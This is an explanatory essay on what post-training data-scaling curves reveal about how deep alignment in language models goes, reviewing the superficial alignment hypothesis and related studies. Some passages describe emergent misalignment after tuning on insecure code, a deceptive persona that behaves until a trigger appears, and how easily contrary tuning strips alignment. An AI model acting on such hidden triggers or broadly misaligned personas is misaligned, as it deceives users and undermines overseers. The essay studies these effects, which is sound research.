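# What post-training data-scaling curves show about the depth of alignment in language models

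## Post-training data, scaling curves and four meanings of depth

Developers train a large language model, a type of neural network, to be an AI assistant in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. During post-training, developers use a far smaller set of examples and feedback to train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. A post-training data-scaling curve plots the assistant's quality against the number of post-training examples, for one fixed pretrained model.

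Developers want these curves for budgeting, since good examples cost money. Researchers also read them as evidence about alignment, the match between what a model tends to do and what its developers intend. The argument is that alignment must be a thin layer over what pretraining taught if a thousand examples do about as much as a hundred thousand, and that it must go deeper if every tenfold increase in examples keeps helping. Both inferences depend on the words "thin" and "deep", which cover at least four properties that can vary independently.

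### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any tuning into an assistant. It can already do a lot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication correctly takes some grasp of the procedure, and continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job takes some model of what each wants.

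A base model lacks a settled habit of answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then runs on into political trivia, calendar facts and what looks like scraped search text, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

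Prompting alone can close part of that gap. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. After post-training, the model answers this way without the samples.

The usual first step in post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses to prompts. SFT uses the same objective as pretraining but on different text. For a prompt x and an example response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the training loss is −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), summed over the tokens of the response. The loss is low when the model gives the response a high probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The formula contains no information about which features of the response mattered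 or what a worse response would have looked like.

Preference tuning supplies some of that missing information. It trains on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those labels. The assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. According to Lambert, SFT pushes the model, token by token, towards one particular response, while preference tuning works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

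Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on a check, such as whether a maths answer is right. The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of another open model, Apertus 1.5, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. It also notes that one line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT.

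These recipes use many examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure without its reinforcement learning, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs, covering chat, mathematics, precise instruction following and other subjects. The study that started the argument over thin alignment used 1,000 examples.

Where pretraining ends is partly a matter of convention. Developers now often finish it with a "midtraining" stage on selected, higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* treats this stage as part of training the base model, whereas Lambert counts it as a post-training technique. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, start most of their experiments from a checkpoint from before midtraining. Where post-training is taken to start affects every post-training curve. A base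 model that has already seen thousands of worked solutions in midtraining may need few more to do well on a maths test, and its post-training curve will then flatten sooner, even though the finished assistant is no different.

### Making a data-scaling curve

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) give a clear example of how to produce a data-scaling curve. They start with a base model rather than a finished assistant, because the assistant's developers have probably already tuned it on the tasks being tested. For each task, such as grade-school maths problems, they leave one copy of the model untouched and tune separate copies on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as far as the training set goes (the maths set has 7,500). Each tuned copy goes through its examples three times. They then score every copy on test questions and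 plot the score against the number of examples.

The number of examples varies, while the base model, the source of the examples and the number of passes over them stay fixed. Each of those fixed choices affects the curve.

When the number of epochs, or passes through the data, is fixed, a larger dataset gives a model both more variety and more training. With three epochs and one example per update, 100 examples give 300 updates and 10,000 examples give 30,000. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the two effects by holding the number of updates constant and repeating smaller datasets more often. Reaching 30,000 updates with 100 examples would take 300 epochs. Curves drawn at fixed updates and at fixed epochs can have different shapes, and only the fixed-update curve isolates the effect of new examples.

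The source of the examples matters too. Ten thousand questions from one website may contain little that the first thousand did not, so a curve can flatten because the examples are repetitive, even when different ones would still help. For this reason, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper with the 1,000 examples, varied prompt diversity, response quality and data quantity in separate experiments.

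For tasks with answers that a program can check, the score is the share of correct answers. Open-ended requests have no such answer, so a judge, either a person or another language model, grades each response or picks the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a given opponent. Zhou and colleagues drew their data-quantity curve from helpfulness grades that an OpenAI chatbot model gave on a six-point scale.

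Saturation is the point beyond which more examples bring no measurable gain on the chosen score. The model may still be improving, however. If it gets 70% of 300 test questions right, chance alone moves its score by two or three percentage points from one sample of questions to another, so a real improvement of three points could easily be mistaken for no improvement.

These curves suit SFT and preference tuning better than reinforcement learning, where the model learns from many of its own responses to each prompt, so counting prompts underestimates the amount of training. Reinforcement learning is a growing part of post-training. Lambert estimates that post-training used only about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards popular, and expects the share at the frontier to keep rising. A curve over SFT examples therefore covers one stage of how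 developers now train a model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues named the thin-layer view the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its standard wording. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a base model can continue a text as a forum argument, an exam paper, a press release or a patient explanation, and on this view alignment teaches it to choose the patient explanation.

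If tuning only selects a format, the examples should show one format across many subjects, so Zhou and colleagues gathered varied prompts and gave the responses a uniform style. They took 750 examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or edited the other 250. They then tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on these 1,000 examples with SFT alone.

Zhou and colleagues drew the corollary that, if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model sufficiently. This connects the hypothesis to data-scaling curves, but only loosely. An early plateau fits the hypothesis, but concluding from it that alignment is superficial requires a further premise that rules out other causes. A curve that keeps rising can count against the hypothesis, but only once "sufficiently" is defined. A forum critique, *The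 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, points out that Zhou and colleagues never define the word, and that a model which responds safely 80% of the time might meet a low enough standard. A curve can pass that mark early and go on rising for a long time, so the rise alone does not refute the corollary.

Other researchers have tried to make the hypothesis testable by splitting it into separate claims. Raghavendra and colleagues find three: that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that post-training teaches style and no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples saturates performance on a task. A data-scaling curve tests only the third. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition. They also observe that people call adaptation superficial for three different reasons: it takes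 few examples, it changes few parameters, or a well-written prompt can achieve the same result without training.

The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues use it for everything that fits a model to its users' tasks and preferences. In AI safety it means, more narrowly, whether a model's tendencies match its developers' intentions, as distinct from its capability, or what it can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling their models "adapted". A curve of maths scores is relevant to alignment in Zhou and colleagues' sense but, on its face, hardly relevant in the safety sense.

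Lambert objects more to the word "superficial" than to the idea behind it. In Lambert's "elicitation view", post-training draws out and amplifies behaviour already in the base model, much as a Formula 1 team spends the season getting more speed out of a fixed chassis and engine. The gains can be large. An earlier version of the argument, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, treats elicitation and the superficial alignment hypothesis as the same theory. The textbook calls them only related, and concedes that as post-training uses more compute, the elicitation view will probably hold only for lighter recipes.

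### Four meanings of depth

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "depth" to mean different things. Four meanings cover most of the literature, and each is easiest to understand through an invented example.

- *Amount* is how much information tuning adds to the base model. Tuning that only makes a model reply in the language of the question adds very little, because one short instruction would have had the same effect.
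- *Content* is whether tuning adds an ability or only a format. A model that could already do long division and now sets out its working in numbered lines has gained a format, whereas a model that could not divide and now can has gained an ability.
- *Reach* is how far the behaviour extends beyond the training prompts. A model that has learned from English examples to refuse to forge prescriptions also refuses when the request arrives in Swahili, halfway through a spreadsheet task.
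- *Durability* is how hard the behaviour is to undo. A shop tunes its assistant on a few hundred of its own sales emails, and the assistant stops correcting customers who have misread a price.

Suppose a developer tunes a model called Heron on 300 geography questions, with responses that admit ignorance wherever the base model would have guessed wrongly. Heron's score on new geography questions stops rising at about 300 examples, so the amount of data needed looks small. The tuning also adds little content, because the base model already gave its wrong guesses lower probability than its right answers, and Heron only learns to express that difference as "I don't know". Yet Heron also admits ignorance about medicine and chess, including in Portuguese, so the behaviour has a long reach. When a customer then tunes Heron on 50 confident product descriptions, it goes back to guessing. Its alignment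 is therefore deep in reach but shallow in the amount of data needed, the content learned and resistance to further tuning.

The developer's curve would have shown only that a small amount of data was enough. Another model could produce the same curve and still bluff about medicine or be unchanged by the product descriptions.

A data-scaling curve gives direct evidence about amount, but only for the behaviour that the researchers scored. Heron's curve, for example, doesn't show whether 300 examples would be enough to make a model polite. The number of examples is also a rough measure of amount, because examples vary in length. The 1,000 examples in *LIMA* come to about 750,000 tokens, while 1,000 one-line answers would contain far fewer. This is one reason Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure amount in bits instead.

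Content, reach and durability each need a separate test. Researchers can test content by separating format mistakes from reasoning mistakes, or by checking whether a well-prompted base model could already do the task. Testing reach requires prompts unlike the training set. The height of a curve scored on such prompts gives some information about reach, but the point where the curve flattens does not.

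Testing durability means trying to undo the behaviour, usually by further tuning in the opposite direction. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) defines "resistance" as a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs when developers try to align it, and "rebound" as an aligned model's quick return towards that distribution under contrary tuning. It proposes that both occur because pretraining uses far more data than alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that, under this theory, the pull back towards the pretrained state grows stronger as tuning moves a model away from it, so a model with more alignment training could lose its alignment faster. If so, durability can fall as the amount of alignment rises, and neither is a reliable guide to the other.

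### Two readings of a thin layer

Suppose that alignment really is thin, at least in amount. That could be reassuring or alarming.

Good behaviour may have taken little tuning because most of it was already there after pretraining, which would be reassuring. Harry Law defends a version of this view in the Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* (April 2026). Human writing is full of norms. People are expected to keep promises and answer accusations, and making an excuse implies that there was a standard to meet. Law argues that a network has to represent these relations to predict such writing, so pretraining leaves it with a rough sense of what counts as help, harm or a reasonable answer. In his view, post-training then changes which parts of what the network has learned show up by default.

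Marks and colleagues propose a mechanism by which a small number of examples could be enough. In their account, a base model can simulate a huge number of characters, and each post-training example is evidence about which one the assistant is. A few lines of dialogue in a novel can lead readers to expect traits that the author has not yet shown. Similarly, a few hundred helpful and honest responses might select a helpful and honest character, along with other traits that none of the responses showed.

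Law considers the objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not thereby a saint, and replies that the actor's training still matters because it gives post-training something to select. Law also says it would count against the view if base models' behaviour did not become more or less human-like as the framing of the prompt changed, or if a system that had never been exposed to human-made material proved just as easy to align.

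The worry is that behaviour learned from little data may be only weakly held in place. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls post-training alignment fundamentally shallow because small amounts of contrary tuning can remove it and it rests on narrow changes within the model. In a post about the assistant character in open models, Anthropic describes those models as "only loosely tethered" to it because ordinary-looking conversations can draw them away. This is strictly a weakness of reach, since nobody has retrained the model, but the distinction makes little difference to a user whose conversation draws the model out of character.

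*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* adds an argument based on how language models predict text. A base model gives some probability to harmful and dishonest writers, because such people wrote part of its training text. A small set of well-behaved examples fits an honest writer, but it fits equally well a dishonest writer who behaves until some trigger appears. The argument applies to SFT on a small set, and the critique exempts RLHF on the grounds that RLHF stops the model from being a pure predictor. The argument also depends on how much probability the base model gave to such deceptive writers in the first place, because a tiny probability would remain tiny after a few examples of good behaviour.

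Marks and colleagues describe two possibilities for what lies under the layer. In the first, called the masked shoggoth after a monster from horror fiction, the network has its own aims and wears the assistant as a mask. In the second, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any aims belong to the simulated assistant. They leave open which is closer to the truth. A data-scaling curve would not help to decide between them, because fitting a mask and selecting a suitable character could both take a thousand examples.

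The two readings can also be true of the same model. The reassuring one is mainly about content and the source of good behaviour, while the alarming one is mainly about durability. Law grants that contrary tuning can remove the post-training layer with surprisingly little data, and claims only that a representation of human norms survives underneath.

Researchers on both sides recommend work on pretraining. Marks and colleagues want to add stories of well-behaved AI systems to the training text, so that post-training has better characters to choose from. *Beyond Safe Data* moves safety training into the pretraining stage, on the grounds that a layer added afterwards is unreliable. The difference between the two views matters more in practice to a developer who is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or let customers tune it, because a good character in the base model is little protection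 if the next person to tune it can select a different one.

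## What early saturation says about a thin layer

The superficial alignment hypothesis is still a dominant view of SFT, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Written out in full, the argument for it from an early plateau runs:

1. The score stops rising after a few examples.
2. The score tracks alignment.
3. The examples added after that point contained something the model had not yet learned.
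4. So the model had little to learn.
5. So alignment is thin.

A flat curve supports only the first line. The second and third need evidence of their own.

### Where the curves flatten

The best-known plateau comes from Zhou and colleagues' data-quantity experiment on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, much smaller than the 65-billion-parameter model behind their headline results. They trained it on sets of Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style, doubling the size until the largest set was 16 times the smallest. Each tuned model answered 300 test prompts five times, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded every answer for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The average grade did not improve as the sets grew. Training a model this small was steadier with at least 2,000 examples, so the curve starts above the 1,000 used for the headline results and doesn't show how the grade rose to its plateau.

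Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, tuned LLaMA models of three sizes on between 336 and 86,060 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and other chatbots. GPT-4 graded the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversation questions, and the researchers averaged three runs because the grades fluctuate. They write in the abstract that general ability plateaus after roughly a thousand examples. This overstates the saturation, because the curve they describe in the body of the paper rises almost throughout, with general ability appearing between 336 and 1,344 examples and improving slowly after that.

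Other abilities in the same study followed different curves. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems kept rising with more data at every model size, up to 110,000 worked solutions. Programming results were irregular for the two smaller models but roughly log-linear for the largest, meaning that each doubling of the data brought a similar gain. Dong and colleagues suspect that their programming examples differed in kind from the test problems, and that only the largest model could generalize from one to the other. Programs checked the maths and code answers, while GPT-4 graded conversation, so some of the contrast between general ability and maths could come from the difference in grading.

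Scores on conventional benchmarks also level off early. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) tuned two open MosaicML models and scored them on 34 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. The 30-billion-parameter model did as well after tuning on a random 1,000 examples as after tuning on the full 56,200. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 5,000 of 59,300 examples to do as well as it did with all of them. The study trained each model only once, because of the cost, so it could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

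The largest study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,070 training runs on 12 base models, but it tests dataset size on only three of those models. It compares 1,000 examples with 20,000 and finds no consistent advantage in accuracy for the larger sets. With only two sizes, it cannot show how accuracy changes between them.

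In more recent papers, the curves flatten at very different points. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tunes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information, and gets most of the improvement from the first 10% to 25% of the data. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding agent's success rate on software problems rises from 6.2% to 57.8% as its training set grows to 60,000 examples, and flattens only beyond 48,000.

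The benefit of more data also depends on the base model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports training models on sets of 8 to 2,048 samples. In mathematics, Qwen models performed about equally well at every size, while Llama models relied heavily on more data. This fits the idea that pretraining largely determines how many examples a model needs. However, these three studies concern skills with fairly definite answers, and none repeats Zhou and colleagues' test of a general assistant on current models.

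The first line of the argument holds reasonably well for general helpfulness in 2023 models, if "stops rising" can include "rises slowly", but it doesn't hold for post-training in general.

### Whether the score tracks alignment

In Jha and colleagues' results, the measured benefit of more data depends on the choice of score. At 30 billion parameters, a model tuned on 1,000 random benchmark-style examples and one tuned on all 56,200 scored equally on the benchmarks. Jha and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to open-ended questions with those of a common opponent, the same base model tuned on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples. The model tuned on the 1,000 benchmark-style examples won 20.5% of these comparisons, while the model tuned on all 56,200 won 39.3%.

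At 7 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, 40.9% against 45.3%. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may also have affected both results. Even so, the claim that "the score saturated" is clearly incomplete without the name of the score.

Neither score measures alignment in the safety sense. Benchmarks of knowledge and reading mostly test what the model learned in pretraining, so both sides should expect a flat line there. A commenter makes this point about standard benchmarks on *MetaAI*, a 2023 forum post subtitled "less is less for alignment", which criticised Zhou and colleagues for reporting none. Another commenter defends human comparisons because leaked or badly written questions can distort benchmark scores.

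The post's more serious objection is that average preference doesn't measure what RLHF is for. Developers use RLHF to make abusive, false or illegal answers rarer, and rare failures hardly change an average. Suppose a model gets a grade of 5 on 99% of its answers and a 1 on the rest, which are abusive. Replacing every abusive answer with one graded 5 would raise its average only from 4.96 to 5.00 on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap, 0.5, between models tuned on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. A curve of average grades would look flat even as the model stopped giving abusive answers.

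One reader of the post notes that "99.7% aligned" could mean either that 99.7% of answers are good or that there is a 99.7% chance that no input will ever produce a harmful answer. A developer could meet the first standard early and still be far from the second.

Zhou and colleagues' grade measures ordinary helpfulness reasonably well, except that only answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get the top mark. The grade's plateau is therefore evidence about how quickly a model learns to be ordinarily helpful, but it provides little evidence about reliability or behaviour under pressure.

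### Whether the added examples had anything left to teach

Zhou and colleagues' own paper contains some of the best evidence that learning did not end at their plateau. They trained their main model on 1,000 single questions and answers, with no conversations. In ten live chats, 45.2% of its turns were excellent and 15 out of 42 failed. They then added 30 dialogues, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. In ten more chats based on the same prompts, excellent turns rose to 76.1% and failures fell to 1 out of 46.

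The test used only ten conversations, and turns within a conversation are not independent. But the retrained model was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in the other three. If the two models were equally good, the same model would win all seven only about once in 64 tries.

Six examples had a similar effect on how the model structured its answers. The model had struggled when a prompt specified the parts an answer should have. After Zhou and colleagues added six examples with such constraints, it could write a marketing plan under the requested headings, although the training set contained no marketing plans.

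Adding 30 dialogues increased the data by only 3% but improved the model a lot, while a 16-fold increase in Stack Exchange answers had brought no improvement. This is probably because the dialogues were a new kind of example and the extra answers were more of the same. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that returns depend on the diversity of prompts as well as the number of examples.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though. The dialogue experiment used the 65-billion-parameter model and labels for each turn, while the quantity experiment used the smaller model and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades. The quantity experiment also tested only single questions, so it could not have detected any improvement in conversation from the extra data. The plateau may therefore reflect the narrow test as well as the narrow data.

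Two other comparisons keep the test fixed. Zhou and colleagues tuned the smaller model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange and, separately, on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The model tuned on the more varied Stack Exchange prompts got significantly higher grades, though the two sites differ in other ways. Jha and colleagues added 5,000 benchmark-style examples to Zhou and colleagues' 1,000. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one tuned on the original 1,000 in 65.1% of comparisons. At 30 billion parameters, they added only 1,000 examples, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model in 46.7% of comparisons, which is no improvement. Adding a different kind of example can therefore sometimes improve a model after more examples of the same kind have stopped helping.

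Repeated prompts don't always cause a plateau either. Dong and colleagues saw steady gains on the maths set, which had about 110,000 solutions to only 7,500 questions, roughly 15 per question. Each new solution presumably showed another route to the answer. More examples help when the model can learn something new from them, which a count of examples does not measure.

The quality of the responses can have the same effect. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* tunes one model on maths solutions written by either a weak or a strong teacher model, with 32 passes through the data. Going from 200 to 800 examples raised average accuracy from 24.5% to 30.1% with the strong teacher, but accuracy fell from 21.6% to 20.2% with the weak one. The student and the source of the problems were the same, so the nearly flat curve with the weak teacher reflects that teacher's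 limits.

A curve may also flatten because large datasets contain a lot of filler. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that small, curated sets can match large ones because much of a large set carries little signal or even works against the desired behaviour. On this account, adding random examples dilutes the useful ones. Harada and colleagues give some reason to doubt that curation helps, at least on their tests. They compared 1,000-example sets and found that Zhou and colleagues' carefully chosen data brought no substantial gain over random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, two much larger collections.

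### Plateaus from training settings

A curve can flatten, or even fall, because of how researchers train the model. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives an extreme case, in which the score falls as the number of distinct examples rises. With the total fixed at 51,200 updates, the open model Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on competition maths and graduate science questions after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples.

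Much of the difference comes from whether the model finishes its answer. Models trained for a single pass finished only 24% of their attempts, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished attempt scores nothing. Repetition stopped helping at about the point where the model could reproduce its training examples almost perfectly. The larger set had too few passes, so someone who looked only at the number of examples would wrongly conclude that 1,600 was more than enough. These tests measured reasoning rather than helpfulness, but the same mistake is possible with any data-scaling curve.

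Fixing the number of passes, as is usual, creates the opposite problem at the low end of the curve, because the smallest datasets get very few updates. Dong and colleagues used three passes. Their paper gives the batch size (the number of examples per update) as 16 in one place and 128 in another, so their smallest set, 336 conversations, produced either about 63 updates or about 8. Zhou and colleagues took their main model from between the fifth and tenth pass over 1,000 examples, after roughly 150 to 310 updates. The general ability that Dong and colleagues saw appear between 336 and 1,344 examples may have come as much from more updates as from more conversations. If so, a few hundred examples with more passes might have been enough, and the curve would bend even earlier.

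Training settings can therefore make the amount of data needed look larger or smaller than it is. To rule this out, researchers have to tune the number of passes separately for each dataset size, then compare the best results.

### From a flat curve to a small lesson

If the score is a good measure, the added examples are varied, and each model has had enough training, the plateau shows that the model had little left to learn from this kind of example by this method. The argument depends on the broader claim that the model had little left to learn by any method.

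Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, show how much those two claims can differ. They tuned a base model with 1 billion parameters on as few as eight three-line examples of the format for a worked answer. In one version even the arithmetic was wrong, and a typical example gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems. The final model solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts. Reinforcement learning reached 35.0% without the eight examples, and 60.7% when it started from a model tuned on thousands of correct worked solutions.

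This strongly supports the idea that SFT can teach a format from very little data. Eight false sums cannot have taught the model arithmetic, yet they prepared it for further training better than real solutions did. The result is weak evidence that post-training as a whole adds little, because tuning on the correct solutions alone gave 43.6% accuracy and reinforcement learning then added about 17 points. Misra and colleagues tried 361 versions of the worked-solution data, and accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The point where an SFT curve flattens may therefore be no guide to the finished model's accuracy. The experiment covers one small model and one maths dataset, and the final accuracy does not show whether reinforcement learning created the ability or drew out one the model already had.

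Something similar may be true of helpfulness. In Zhou and colleagues' human comparisons, judges preferred answers from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, 54% of the time and those from the 1,000-example model 24% of the time, according to the figures reproduced in *MetaAI*. Claude had fewer parameters (52 billion against 65 billion) but much more alignment training. Differences in pretraining could explain the gap. Still, the plateau is weak evidence that little remained to learn when an assistant of similar size was clearly ahead.

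Harada and colleagues found independent support for the idea that tuning teaches a model little. Datasets brought larger gains when they had lower perplexity, meaning that the base model already predicted their text well. Perplexity also predicted the gains better than text length or topic similarity did. This suggests that tuning mostly selects from what the model can already do. However, most of these runs used only 1,000 examples. Unfamiliar material may need more data before it helps, in which case a study of small datasets would favour familiar material even if the model could eventually learn more from the unfamiliar kind.

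### Small datasets with a long reach

The last step of the argument is to infer that the layer is thin because there was little to learn. If "thin" refers only to the amount learned, this is almost a restatement. But the inference fails if "thin" also means that the layer affects only a narrow range of behavior, because work on emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of learning can change behavior broadly.

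In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that had already gone through alignment training and fine-tuned them on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming, and that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

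Betley and colleagues' most informative control presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Curves of how often each model writes insecure code could look much the same, reaching the same plateau after the same number of examples, even though only one model had changed its behaviour on almost every subject.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation of how so few examples can do this. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that exists before the harmful tuning and is common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking those directions during tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without harmful tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. These results fit Marks and colleagues' proposal that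 a few examples can select a character the model could already represent.

The same work finds that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more domains increases broad misalignment, so the number of examples alone does not determine how broadly a model becomes misaligned.

Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and tries to explain the effect as ordinary generalisation based on how similarly the base model represents the training data and test questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the damage is uneven across questions. They used a model's activations on the questions before the narrow tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, and this worked even with activations from the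 pretrained model. In both accounts, how far the misalignment spreads depends heavily on what the model already represents, so the size of the tuning set is a poor guide to it.

"Few examples" here means thousands. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) catalogues 41 datasets reported to cause the effect. In its own tests, it uses only datasets of at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from too little data. Four thousand examples is still within the range where the curves for general helpfulness flatten.

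All these experiments concern the spread of bad behaviour, and good behaviour might spread less easily. Zhou and colleagues found limited but encouraging evidence that it does spread. They examined their model's answers to 20 test prompts with no related format in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. Of these answers, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. On 50 randomly chosen prompts, most of which had a related training example, the figures were 50% and 12%. With samples this small, the differences could easily be chance. Still, training on a thousand examples produced behaviour that carried over to unfamiliar requests.

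### How far a plateau should move a reader

A plateau is still some evidence that alignment is thin in amount. How much depends on how often a plateau would appear if alignment were deep, and Bayes' rule makes the dependence explicit. Suppose that a reader starts at even odds between thin and deep. If alignment is thin, a plateau is very likely, say with probability 0.9. If alignment is deep, a plateau could still come from redundant examples, unsuitable training settings or a test with no room at the top, so give it a probability of 0.6. After seeing a plateau, the reader should believe that alignment is thin with probability

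0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60.

The plateau has moved the reader from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that the researchers use a test with known headroom, meaning they have checked that better answers would receive higher scores. A deep layer would then be much less likely to produce a plateau. If that probability falls to 0.2, the result is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82.

These probabilities are invented, but the comparison holds more generally. The size of the update depends on the ratio between them, which is 1.5 for the ordinary test and 4.5 for the test with headroom. A sceptic who starts at 20% would move to 27% after the first and 53% after the second. If "thin" means short in reach, the emergent misalignment results suggest that a plateau is about equally likely whether or not the layer is thin. The ratio is then close to 1, so seeing a plateau should barely change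 the reader's estimate.

Repeating the ordinary test adds limited evidence because the published plateaus are far from independent. Several use the same datasets, similar single-question tests and closely related judges, so one shared flaw could flatten all their curves. Five independent plateaus, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise a 50% probability to 88%. Three would give only about 3.4, less than the 4.5 from a single study on a test with known headroom.

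## What continued improvement says about a thin layer

The case against a thin layer starts from curves that do not flatten:

1. The score keeps rising as developers add examples.
2. The rise is not only a matter of format.
3. So post-training teaches the model something substantial.
4. So alignment is not thin.

A rising curve is in one respect better evidence than a flat one, because repetitive examples and tests with scores already near the maximum can hide learning but can't make scores rise. Most of the doubt about a rising curve is over what kind of learning produced it and whether that learning has much to do with alignment.

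### Accuracy from 100 to 10,000 examples

The main evidence comes from Raghavendra and colleagues, who tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on separate datasets for grade-school maths, programming, instruction following and multihop questions. A multihop question requires two facts in sequence. For example, to name the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, the model first has to identify her as Shirley Temple.

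Accuracy on every task closely followed a power law, P = aD^(1/b), where P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that differ for each model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/b), so a small b means a steep curve. The table shows what the published constants imply for Llama 3 8B.

| Task (training set) | b | Accuracy at 100 examples | Accuracy at the largest size | Relative gain per doubling |
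| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 7.66 | 36% | 62% (7,500 examples) | 9.5% |
| Multihop questions | 7.77 | 21% | 32% (2,700) | 9.3% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 11.90 | 46% | 64% (5,000) | 6.0% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38% | 48% (10,000) | 3.3% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33% | 40% (10,000) | 3.0% |

A hundred times as much data raises the programming score by only seven points. The two instruction-following rows use the same model and test, but one curve is much steeper. Conifer's prompts contain explicit constraints, like the test's, while Dolly's are plainer questions. The slope therefore depends partly on how closely the examples resemble the test.

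The choice of base model mattered more than the number of examples. On the fitted maths curves, Llama 3 8B reaches 36% with 100 examples, while the older Llama 2 7B reaches only about 22% with 7,500. The curves for different base models did not cross, so adding examples did not change their ranking. Defenders of the thin-layer view can fairly cite this result, even though it comes from the best-known study against it.

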